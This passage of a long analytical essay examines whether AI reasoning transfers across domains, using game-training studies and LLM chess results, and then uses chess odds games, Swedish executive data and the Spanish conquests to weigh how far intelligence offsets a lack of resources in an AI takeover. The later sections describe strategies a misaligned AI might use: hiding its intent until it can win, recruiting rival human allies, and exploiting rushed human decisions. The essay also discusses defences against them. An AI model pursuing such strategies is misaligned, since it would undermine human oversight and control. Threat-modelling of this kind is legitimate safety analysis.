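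| Type of test | Before training | Games with reasoning | Ordinary problems with reasoning | Games without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 54.9 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 50.9 |
| Keeping track of objects and positions | 59.5 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics | 32.5 | 45.7 | 40.6 | 10.7 |
| Knowledge | 42.9 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 34.5 |

The gains from training on games get smaller as the tests become less like games, from 28.5 points in logic to 6.7 in knowledge. The last column shows that a model that learned to copy moves without the reasoning got worse at everything, so evidently the reasoning carried over rather than the moves.

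Training on ordinary problems worked nearly as well as training on games, with an average of 60.8% compared with 62.5%, and it worked better for one of the three other models tested. In both cases, part of the gain must come from imitating a larger, more capable model. Increasing the variety of games from four families to 23, with the amount of data held constant, raised the average from 59.1% to 63.5%.

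### From mathematics and programming outward

Developers train language models far more on mathematics and programming than on noughts and crosses, so transfer from those domains matters more in practice. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 publicly available models before and after reinforcement learning. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most were trained on mathematics, programming or both. On average, they gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.2 points in the others.

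The results behind these averages vary widely. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain but lost 23 in other domains. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in its own domain and 24 in others.

Training on mathematics usually made models better at programming, and vice versa. Models trained only on programming improved by 9 points at programming and 15 at mathematics. But training on either or both barely changed scores (−0.3 points) on questions about subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the tasks. A proof and a program both proceed by exact steps, while a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements in a long document. Training on one subject like law or finance didn't necessarily help with another. After training on finance, one model's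 score at checking claims against tables fell from 64% to 48%.

A result from Hu and colleagues' own training experiment doesn't fit this explanation well. They trained a small model on 40,000 questions from subjects outside mathematics and programming, and it got better at mathematics but worse at the type of question it had practised. They suggest that less structured reasoning includes the structured kind, but that wouldn't explain why the model got worse at the practised type.

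Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, found that training a model in mathematics can make it worse even at programming. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one domain at a time. Mathematics training raised its average score on logic puzzles from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average programming score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Training on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth raised its score on a mathematics test from 56.4% to 68.4%.

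### New ability or better use of old ability

Some of this apparent transfer may only be a model learning how to answer questions. Before training, the model that Li and colleagues used scored 0.3% on the house-and-phone puzzles. It scored 21% after training on mathematics and 31% after training on programming. Another version, already trained to follow instructions, started at 31.5% and scored 29.7% after the same mathematics training. The first version probably had some of the necessary ability from the start, and almost any practice at giving answers would have brought it out.

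The gains in SPIRAL are open to the same doubt. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse than random play in both noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker. After training only on noughts and crosses, its win rate in a dice game it had never practised rose from 0.2% to 97.6%. Noughts and crosses can hardly have taught it to play a dice game, so it had probably learned to follow the rules of a game and state a move clearly. The SPIRAL models that had already received instruction or reasoning training gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points on the eight tests, which is probably a better estimate of how much new ability the three games added.

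The model in ChessArena had already received such training, and it still gained 22 points on logic puzzles after training on chess. But the tests ran with its extended reasoning mode switched off, and after the chess training it wrote more steps and checked its answers more often. The chess training may have restored its habit of reasoning at length without making its reasoning better.

Carrying over a habit of checking one's work is still a kind of transfer, and a valuable one, but it can't keep producing ten-point gains once a model has the habit. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure five such skills separately: calculation, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and checking for errors. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, training on mathematics carried over only weakly to tasks that need little reasoning. Reinforcement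 learning preserved a better balance among the five skills than training by imitation did.

All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 4 to 8 billion. The leading models are presumably much larger and may transfer more because they have more knowledge to connect, but the little evidence on size doesn't support this. Hu and colleagues found that as model size increased, gains within the trained domain grew more than gains outside it. It is hard to run the same test on a leading model because its developers have trained it on so many domains that few are new to it.

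### Strong at mathematics, weak at chess

The leading models do allow a test in the other direction, from general ability to chess. If reasoning skill carried over freely, a model that can solve research problems in mathematics should also play excellent chess. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

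Yet language models have been weak at chess. In 2025 none of the 13 that ChessArena tested could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like an average amateur, and some did worse than a player who moved at random. *ChessBench* (2026), which Anthropic's Claude wrote in July as a summary of a public ranking, rates the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1149, which is about the level of a casual player.

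The models also made illegal moves. ChessBench scores legality by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.81, so it made an illegal move in up to 19% of its games. People who know the rules seldom do this. When a version of Claude Opus received a list of the legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%.

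*ChessBench* goes a little too far in concluding that language models have no adequate internal picture of the board. More than a quarter of Claude's moves were illegal even when it had a list of the legal ones, so some of the errors must have another cause, such as writing a move in the wrong form.

Liu and colleagues identified the weakness more precisely. When given the position, the best reasoning models they tested could almost always name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves. Given only the moves so far, DeepSeek-R1 rebuilt the board correctly in 5 of 100 cases. So these models can apply the rules but lose track of the position. Most people would too without a board, though strong players can manage it.

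*Game Arena* (2026) found a similar weakness in models from early 2026. The weaker ones made more illegal moves as the game went on. All of the models tended to start with the Sicilian Defence, one of the most popular openings in human games. Presumably they could rely on memory for the first few moves but had to work out the later ones.

Newer models play considerably better. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (November 2026) ranks 39 language models by their games against each other. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest rating, 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1437. Claude Fable 5.2 and the older Gemini 3.1 Pro both have 1315. The scale sets the weakest model at zero, so we cannot compare these ratings with human ones. But with a lead of 333 points, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 87% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same gap applied on ChessBench's scale, the best rating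 there would now be about 1480 instead of 1149.

Another comparison gives higher figures. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes Queen, a language model with special chess training, which reached 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess ratings. Queen's expected score was 97.4% against a general model called Sol and 94.6% against a version of Gemini. We can turn the Elo formula around to find the gaps:

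gap = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.974 the gap is about 630 points, and for p = 0.946 it is about 500. That puts Sol at roughly 2070 and Gemini at roughly 2200, both well above the average Lichess player. Each model played only 32 games, all against chess engines, so these ratings are rough.

No single number measures how well the best general models now play chess. They are clearly past the beginner level and probably somewhere between a decent amateur and a strong club player, but they are still far weaker than a chess engine. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), five people rated from 1700 to 2400 found the best move 40% to 75% of the time on a set of new puzzles. The best model scored less than 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, but models have improved since then.

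In chess, GPT-6 Astra, which helped solve famous problems in mathematics, ranks slightly below Gemini 4 Carbon, a smaller model from Google. This may be partly because Gemini used more tokens per move, about 16,000 (roughly 12,000 words), compared with 6,700 for GPT-6 Astra and 2,200 for Claude Fable 5.2. Even so, we would not usually call a person gifted at chess if they needed 12,000 words of reasoning per move to play at club level.

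Training can reduce the weakness, since Queen gained 915 points over seven rounds of training on the results of a chess engine's search. General models probably play badly because their developers have had little reason to train them on chess. The weakness hardly matters in practice, because a model with access to a computer can run Stockfish. But it shows that great skill in mathematics does not automatically bring great skill in a game that also depends on exact reasoning.

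### Which domains are like chess

A developer who can train a model directly on a task doesn't need skill to carry over from other domains. Direct training is easiest in domains like chess, where the rules are fixed and known, practice takes few resources, and there is a clear, quick test of success. Most real work meets these conditions only in part.

| Domain | Fixed, known rules | Cheap practice | Clear, quick test |
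|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs | Yes | Yes for whether a proof is correct, no for whether the result is interesting |
| Programming | Mostly | Yes | Yes for whether a program passes its tests, less so for whether it meets the user's needs |
| Planning research | No | No, because a project can take months or years | No |
| Politics | Only in part, and the players can change them | No, because real decisions happen once | Clear for an election, but slow and hard to trace to any one decision |

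Most domains include both questions that can be checked quickly and questions that can't. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof, but mathematicians may not know for decades whether a new definition will be fruitful. In politics, a campaign can show two advertisements to different groups and find out overnight which one raises more money, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a different treaty would have prevented a war.

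Simulated voters or rival negotiators would make it easy for a machine to practise politics, but the machine would learn to persuade the simulation. What it learned would apply to real people only as far as the simulation resembled them. Chess does not have this problem, because a practice game follows exactly the same rules as a championship game.

Where there is no quick test, a model has to rely on imitating human judgement or on transfer from other domains. Mathematics and programming are the most obvious sources of transfer, but *Breaking Barriers* reports poor results for law, finance and medicine. Those results are a warning for planning research, which often lacks even the questions with known answers that those subjects have.

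### Choosing between research proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this sort of judgement in *TASTE*. They gave language models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

Guessing would produce 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs, luck matters a lot. The standard deviation for pure guessing is

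√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about five percentage points. Someone who flipped a coin for each pair would therefore usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best model was only just at the upper end of that range. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. These models are much better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, but there is no sign that their judgement of research proposals improved as well.

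The test's obvious weakness is that it measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would succeed. Experts can share a fashion or a mistake, so a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. The human figure of 77% also means that people disagree about nearly a quarter of the pairs. But nobody has a better standard, because finding out which proposal was better would require carrying out both projects in each pair and waiting for the results, which is also why this kind of judgement is hard to train.

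### What has to be shared

A training method can work in several domains without any skill carrying over between them, and the two are easy to confuse. The method behind AlphaZero worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but Google DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so the Go network used nothing the chess network had learned.

A language model uses one network for every task, so what it learns in one domain can affect its work in another. Whether this helps depends on the steps the two tasks share. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth argued similarly that, in people, practice at one task improves another only as far as the two have elements in common. For example, splitting a problem into cases is useful in poker, logic puzzles and mathematics, and this skill transferred between them, whereas knowing when to give up a bishop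 for a knight is useful mainly in chess.

This explanation is incomplete, because we often recognise a shared step only after seeing the transfer, and because it doesn't explain why mathematics training sometimes harms programming. It does roughly predict that a machine far ahead of people in mathematics will also be good at the parts of other work that consist of long, exact reasoning, such as a lawyer's calculation of damages. The same skill would help less in deciding whether a witness is lying.

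Developers can also reduce the need for far transfer by training on more domains. In GAMESMITH, a wider variety of games improved every type of score. A model that has practised a thousand kinds of task has probably practised something close to the next one, so it can become broadly capable even if each skill carries over only to similar tasks. This works best where performance can be tested quickly, and judgement about research or politics may lag behind as long as nobody can test it that way.

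## How far skill makes up for a shortage of resources

A machine could be far better than people at planning, persuasion and research and still start with almost no resources of its own. People control the armies, the power stations and the factories that make its chips. Forecasts of a machine takeover therefore depend on how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources. Chess offers a way to measure this through odds games, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

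### The grandmaster argument

In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences, 2008), Yudkowsky describes how, oddly, one can predict the outcome of an intelligent agent's actions without predicting the actions themselves. He doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov would make against an ordinary grandmaster, but he expects Kasparov to win. Similarly, someone whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict any of the turns, but can predict that they will arrive, as long as the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

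Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, applied the chess example to a conflict between humanity and an advanced AI. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, quotes Miles as saying that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent", so there is little point in going into the details of the fight. In steps, the argument is:

1. An amateur who plays a grandmaster can't say which moves will decide the game, but can be almost certain of losing.
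2. A superintelligence would be at least that much better than people at getting its way in the real world.
3. So if its goals conflicted with ours, we should expect to lose, even if nobody can describe how.

In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a character who denies that large gaps in skill exist reasons that a chess professional who has played three times as many games may be only 10% better at attacking two pieces at once with a knight. That could be true of a single trick, but a game contains dozens of decisions, and small advantages add up. This is a good reply to someone who feels safe because they can't think of a way for a machine to win.

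The usual objection is that the argument assumes an equal start. *Belief in Intelligence* remarks that we can predict that a friend will reach the airport even if we don't know where in the city the drive begins. The prediction holds only if every possible starting point is close enough. If the flight leaves in an hour and the car is 300 miles away, the friend will miss it however well they drive. A new AI might likewise start so far behind humanity in money, weapons and machinery that no plan would work.

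### A weak player with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal tested this objection by playing odds games against Stockfish. They estimated their own rating at about 1100 and put Stockfish 14 at 3549. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,449 points gives the weaker player about a 1 in 1.3 million chance in an equal game.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | titotal's lead in material | titotal's win rate |
|---|---|---|
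| Queen | 30% | about 90% |
| Two bishops | 18% | about 50% |
| Rook | 15% | about 2% |

The first figure comes from ten games, of which titotal lost one. The last comes from about fifty games with a single win. The lead in material is measured in the values that beginners learn, in which a full army is worth 39 points and a queen 9.

titotal won by avoiding serious mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. At queen odds the sides start with 39 points and 30. If they exchange all their knights and bishops, 27 points face 18, so a 30% lead becomes a 50% lead, and Stockfish has fewer pieces with which to set traps.

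Rook odds were much harder because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use the extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. A resource helps only if its owner can use it before the contest is decided.

A material advantage is also worth less to a weaker player. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and chess engine developer quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player of international master strength, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If people in a conflict with a machine are like the eight-year-old, their factories and armies will help them less than one would expect from a list of their assets.

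titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance in resources that intelligence can't overcome. A weaker AI that people control might also defeat a stronger one that they don't, if people gave it enough to work with. titotal didn't claim to know what would correspond to a queen in a real conflict, only that victory for the more intelligent side isn't obvious.

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. Several replies to the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed out that Stockfish chooses its moves assuming perfect replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses against perfect play, so it doesn't favor moves that an amateur would find confusing. Strong human players do. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, once gave away his queen in every game of a series on Chess.com and still reached a rating of 2500 there. The readers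 therefore expected an engine built for odds games to do much better than Stockfish had.

### Engines built to play from behind

Volunteers connected with Leela Chess Zero have built a family of programs for odds games, in which one side starts with missing pieces. Anyone can play these programs on Lichess. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), ordinary Leela networks got much worse as more pieces were missing. They had learned from games with a full set, so without bishops they played as if the bishops were still there, neglecting the weak pawns that bishops would have protected.

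The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that in the training games, an earlier version of Leela played at knight odds against an engine that imitated strong human play. The table shows Leela's later results against people.

| Opponent | Leela's missing pieces | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
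| Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14 to 2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5 to 4.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 20 to 14 |

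Before Leela, the engine Komodo Dragon had the best result against grandmasters at knight odds and a similar speed, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more than it did. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games, and had earlier drawn a match at queen odds with even less time on the clock.

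The Jerusalem event in November 2025 is the best test, because the players had plenty of time and could win prize money. Their ratings ranged from 1900 to 2463 and averaged 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela ran on one or two home computers, played up to 12 games at once and moved at blitz speed.

Leela scored 22 points out of 31 (71%) at rook odds, which implies a rating of 2321, about 155 points above its average opponent. Its true rating may be higher, because many of the players were aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their ratings. No player beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 92%. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's.

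From these games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that at long time limits, Leela giving rook odds is evenly matched with a human rated about 2400, the level of an international master. At knight odds, the human would need a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. The knight estimate is much less certain because the event included only two games at those odds, both of which Leela won. Hardly anyone is rated 2400 or higher, so nearly everybody would lose a match to a machine that had given up a rook. titotal had beaten Stockfish when the engine played without a queen, but one reader offered to bet that titotal couldn't win anything close to 90% of games against the version of Leela trained for queen odds.

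Skill could evidently overcome a much larger handicap than titotal's games suggested, though there was still a limit. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 blitz games in which it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters and at least nine international masters failed before Xiong succeeded. The next best player scored 25 to 32. Xiong had a losing record on the first day and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had helped.

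The stronger side had learned to win with fewer pieces, and a strong human then learned to beat it by practising. In a conflict with a superintelligence, people might have to win on their first attempt, without practice. The superintelligence might also lack practice, whereas the Leela programs had played more than a million odds games by December 2025.

### What a few more minutes are worth

In the discussion *Queen for Knight challenge* (Whittington, 2026), the chess programmer Chris Whittington objected that blitz results prove little because players make careless mistakes too easily at that speed. Kaufman replied that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plays about as well as someone rated 2200 with half an hour, and agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games.

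The Jerusalem results allow a rough measurement. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of 2909. With 90 minutes for each player, its results corresponded to 2321. The difference is nearly 600 points, while the usual gap between blitz and long games is about 500.

The Leela Chess Zero project estimated in 2024 that each point of material was worth about 70 rating points in odds games. At that rate, 600 rating points equal between eight and nine points of material, or almost a queen. The comparison is loose because the estimate comes mainly from faster games and an earlier version of Leela, but time to think was clearly worth a large amount of material to the human players.

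Very small amounts of time also mattered. Beating Leela in the queen-for-knight challenge took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second per move added over a minute to the original three minutes. Leela's performance was more than 100 points higher without the extra time, although players had also gained experience by the time they received it.

Leela spent only a second or two on each move, so longer time limits mainly helped the humans, who could use the time to look for traps and safe exchanges. A fast machine in the real world would benefit from forcing people to make many urgent decisions with no time to check them, as in blitz chess. People would do better if they could slow things down, for example by requiring a waiting period before any system takes certain steps.

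### Why assuming a perfect opponent made Leela weaker

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a change in Leela's search that produced part of its improvement. An ordinary Leela search explores one line of play after another, returning more often to moves that have turned out well for the side making them. The longer it runs, the closer the opponent's predicted replies come to perfect play. This is useful in an equal game, but in an odds game the search misses the opponent's likely mistakes.

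Search-contempt keeps the ordinary method for Leela's own moves. For the opponent's moves, it stops updating after a set number of visits to a position and from then on picks replies in fixed proportions:

chance of examining a reply = visits to that reply before the limit / limit

Suppose the limit is 10, and that by then the search has looked at the correct answer to a trap 7 times and at a tempting mistake 3 times. Leela wins 90% of the time after the mistake and 5% after the correct answer. A quiet alternative would give it a 10% chance whatever the opponent did. An ordinary search eventually sends almost all its visits to the correct answer, values the trap at about 5% and chooses the quiet move. Search-contempt goes on expecting the mistake 30% of the time and values the trap at

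0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%

so it sets the trap. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, extra computing power improved the results at first and then made them worse. The developers had therefore limited the search to about 800 positions a move at queen odds. This left some computing power unused, which they could put to use with search-contempt.

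The gain is about 370 Elo points if we compare the best result in each column and treat the percentages as expected scores. Against people online, the gain was about 150, so the single opponent in the test may have been unusually easy to exploit. It is still a large improvement for a program that gained no chess knowledge and only stopped overestimating its opponent.

Raw strength is therefore a poor guide to what a machine can do when it starts at a disadvantage. A planner that assumes everyone else is as clever as it is will reject plans that would have worked. One of titotal's readers imagined an AI that never sends a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes the staff would recognise the danger. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, including their mistakes, so in this respect they probably start out closer to Leela than to Stockfish.

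It is less clear how much of the gain depends on understanding humans in particular. Lichess describes Leela retreating a knight just to avoid an exchange, a move that an equally strong opponent would probably punish, and aiming for pawn structures that people seldom see. But Kaufman says the side with less material should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, since it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. In his tests, the odds programs did far better than normal engines against programs that imitate people, and he expected their advantage to be smaller against traditional engines.

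KataGo's main developer described a more general method in a reply to titotal. In some of KataGo's training games, one side may search up to eight times as much as the other, and both sides are given this information. The side that searches more learns to make the game complicated, and the other learns to keep it simple. Since both use the same network, tricks that rely on surprise soon stop working, and the tactics that remain are presumably useful against many opponents.

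People can feel that the result is their own fault. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* compares a game against Leela to "playing chess while tired", because the human keeps making mistakes. Another participant in the queen-for-knight discussion noted that an engine that far behind can't win, or even draw, unless the human makes mistakes.

This also suggests a defence. Leela's advantage in skill disappears once the side with more pieces has competent help. Kaufman refused to pay the prize to anyone suspected of using an engine, because a player with an extra queen and Stockfish's advice would hardly ever lose. titotal's suggestion about a weaker AI under human control works the same way, but people would need to be able to trust that AI, whereas there is no risk of Stockfish secretly helping Leela.

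### What chess leaves out

In chess, both sides see the whole board, pieces never change sides, nobody can invent new ones, and the rules fix when the game starts. titotal accepts that most of these differences between chess and the real world favor the more intelligent side.

Hidden information helps the side with more to hide, which at first would be the machine. People can't use their larger army if they don't know that a conflict has begun. But people also have secrets, such as the positions of nuclear submarines, an example one reader gave. A machine couldn't work out those positions by reasoning alone if it lacked the data. People can also inspect a machine's messages and internal workings, which a chess player can't do to an opponent.

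The choice of when to start may matter more. A grandmaster playing without a queen can't postpone the game, but a machine in a hopeless position could behave well and wait. Several readers thought this made titotal's scenario unrealistic, since a clever AI would make friends, gather resources and avoid a fight until it could win. titotal's case is strongest if people catch the machine early, while it still depends on their electricity and servers and would find it "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". But catching it early is itself a contest of intelligence. Waiting is also risky for the machine, because its developers may replace it or discover its plans.

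New technology would eventually favor a superintelligence, because it would invent faster than people. In the short run, people would have the advantage because they own the laboratories and factories, and a superintelligence that designed a better weapon would still have to get someone to build it.

Alliances could help either side. titotal imagines all the world's armies combined against one AI, but governments that distrust each other might not cooperate, and some people might see an advantage in helping the AI. But a rogue AI could also face other AI systems as well as people.

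Chess players also take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person gains little from its speed while it waits for the person to move. Outside chess, it could act a thousand times during that wait. This advantage is largest for work done inside computers and smallest for work that involves moving heavy objects.

People can change many of the rules they live by, an advantage that chess players don't have. One reader thought that human institutions were fragile and had survived only because no inhuman opponent had ever tried to break them. The reader's example was Operation Bernhard, a Nazi plan to flood Britain with forged banknotes. Another reader replied that the government could have issued new notes and used tax and bank records to restore people's wealth. That seems right for a slow attack that people notice, but doing all this in an afternoon would be harder.

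The size of humanity's lead in resources is also uncertain. Developers already give AI systems substantial resources. OpenAI, for example, ran about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem. An AI that misused resources it already had would start with more than we might expect of a new system.

### Intelligence and success among Swedish executives

If intelligence reliably brought power, the most intelligent people should hold most of the powerful positions. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) tested something close to this with Swedish military records. Nearly all Swedish men born between 1951 and 1978 took the army's tests at about 18. The data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies.

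The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) had scored higher than 83% of men in cognitive ability, which corresponds to an IQ of about 114. He had scored higher than 92% in noncognitive ability, which psychologists judged in an interview and which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. He was also taller than 74% of men. Noncognitive ability mattered nearly twice as much as cognitive ability for predicting who became a chief executive.

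A weighted combination of all three traits put the median chief executive of a large company in the top 5%. But for every chief executive of a large company, more than 100 other men in management had a better combination than that median. The traits also explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large companies' chief executives received. According to Science Norway, the researchers suggested that many of the cleverest people may not want the stress of the job. That can't explain everything, since the men in this comparison had already chosen careers in management.

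Intelligence therefore helps people reach powerful positions, but it is far from enough. This is evidence against expecting a slightly cleverer machine to take control of anything. It is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because even the cleverest Swede was within the human range and had no more hours in a day than anyone else. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would also be better than people at judging character, staying calm and persuading a board of directors, so it would have an advantage in much of what the army's psychologists measured.

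### The conquistadors

A more worrying precedent is the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo cites these cases to argue that an AI would not need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. His 2020 talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as mainly a diplomatic process, in which the conqueror wins one fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next.

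Kokotajlo argues that Spanish technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, they mostly fought with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. On this view, an AI might prevail with only somewhat better tools and a talent for choosing allies.

One objection is that disease explains much of the conquistadors' success. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before its final siege and killed a large part of the population. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and his death led to a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo expected the histories to show that disease in Peru had mattered mostly by reducing the number of troops and starting the war. Disease doesn't explain how the Portuguese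 under Afonso de Albuquerque took major ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, but they conquered ports rather than whole empires. The American cases are therefore better evidence about societies already in crisis than about societies in general.

Historians also object that "the Spanish" did not conquer Mexico by themselves. Kokotajlo says that 98% of Cortés's army was native. A commenter on the talk, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, says that local peoples wanted allies against each other and used the newcomers for their own purposes. For years afterwards, the Spanish ruled through local leaders and existing systems of tribute, and only slowly gained direct control. The surviving Spanish accounts make these events harder to judge because, as Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, they present the conquest as a just war and treat the native population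 as childlike. This is a reason to be careful with stories of clever Spaniards and naive locals.

This objection mostly affects how we explain the conquest. Cortés's allies had good reasons to join him, and some, such as the Tlaxcalans, kept special privileges, but Spain still ended up ruling Mexico. An AI could gain power in a similar way if rival companies or governments each found it useful against the others, since it would then never face humanity's combined resources.

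The Spaniards were presumably no more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. They had some better equipment and more experience with unfamiliar peoples, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. The conquests show that a small force can overcome a huge disadvantage when the other side is divided, but they can't show how much extra intelligence would add.

Successful expeditions are also the ones people remember. When someone at the talk asked about failures, Kokotajlo guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved or otherwise died. He said Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same. A low success rate would be only partly reassuring with AI, because there could be many attempts. If each of 50 independent attempts had a 2% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts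 would not be independent, since people could learn from the early failures if they noticed them.

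## Problems on which greater intelligence gains little

A strong enough chess program can give up a rook and still beat nearly everyone, but in noughts and crosses extra skill soon stops helping. The game has fewer than 6,000 possible positions, and anyone can learn in an afternoon never to lose. Two such players always draw, and a superintelligence playing against one of them couldn't do any better because there is no better move to find.

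Some real tasks also have a ceiling that people already reach. A careful proofreader spells nearly every word correctly, so a machine can only beat the proofreader on speed and cost. In other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do. A roulette wheel with 37 pockets pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a bet loses 1/37 of the stake (2.7%) on average, whatever system the gambler uses.

Even that limit depends on what the gambler knows. In 1961 the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a wearable computer that timed a roulette ball and wheel and predicted roughly where the ball would land. Thorp put their expected profit at 44% of each bet, while everyone else at the table could predict the spin no better than before.

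### Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can greatly outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. Chess is one of them, because human limitations matter so much in it. Many other tasks, they think, have a high "irreducible error", which even perfect judgement can't remove because the outcomes are partly random. They argue that people are already close to that limit.

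"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

Scott Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things, but admits in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he has found no decisive refutation of their argument on this point. He treats forecasting as a test case. If AI reaches the level of the best people and then stops improving, the human level may be special in other fields too. If AI keeps improving past that level, we should expect it to do the same in persuasion and research. In July 2026, he thought two years would settle the question.

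### AI against superforecasters

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts' economic and political predictions were barely better than random guesses. He later identified a small group of people who were much better, and called them superforecasters. ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, compares them with AI. Leaving aside adjustments for difficulty, its score is

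score = 100 × (1 − √(average squared error))

If someone gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Harford gives the scores as of October in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026).

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone who answers 50% every time | 50 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| Best specialised AI system | 68.8 |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
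| Someone who is certain and always right | 100 |

The best AI systems are language models with extra software that searches for news, splits a question into parts and combines several forecasts. Language models without this software scored just over 61.

Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from a year of progress and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

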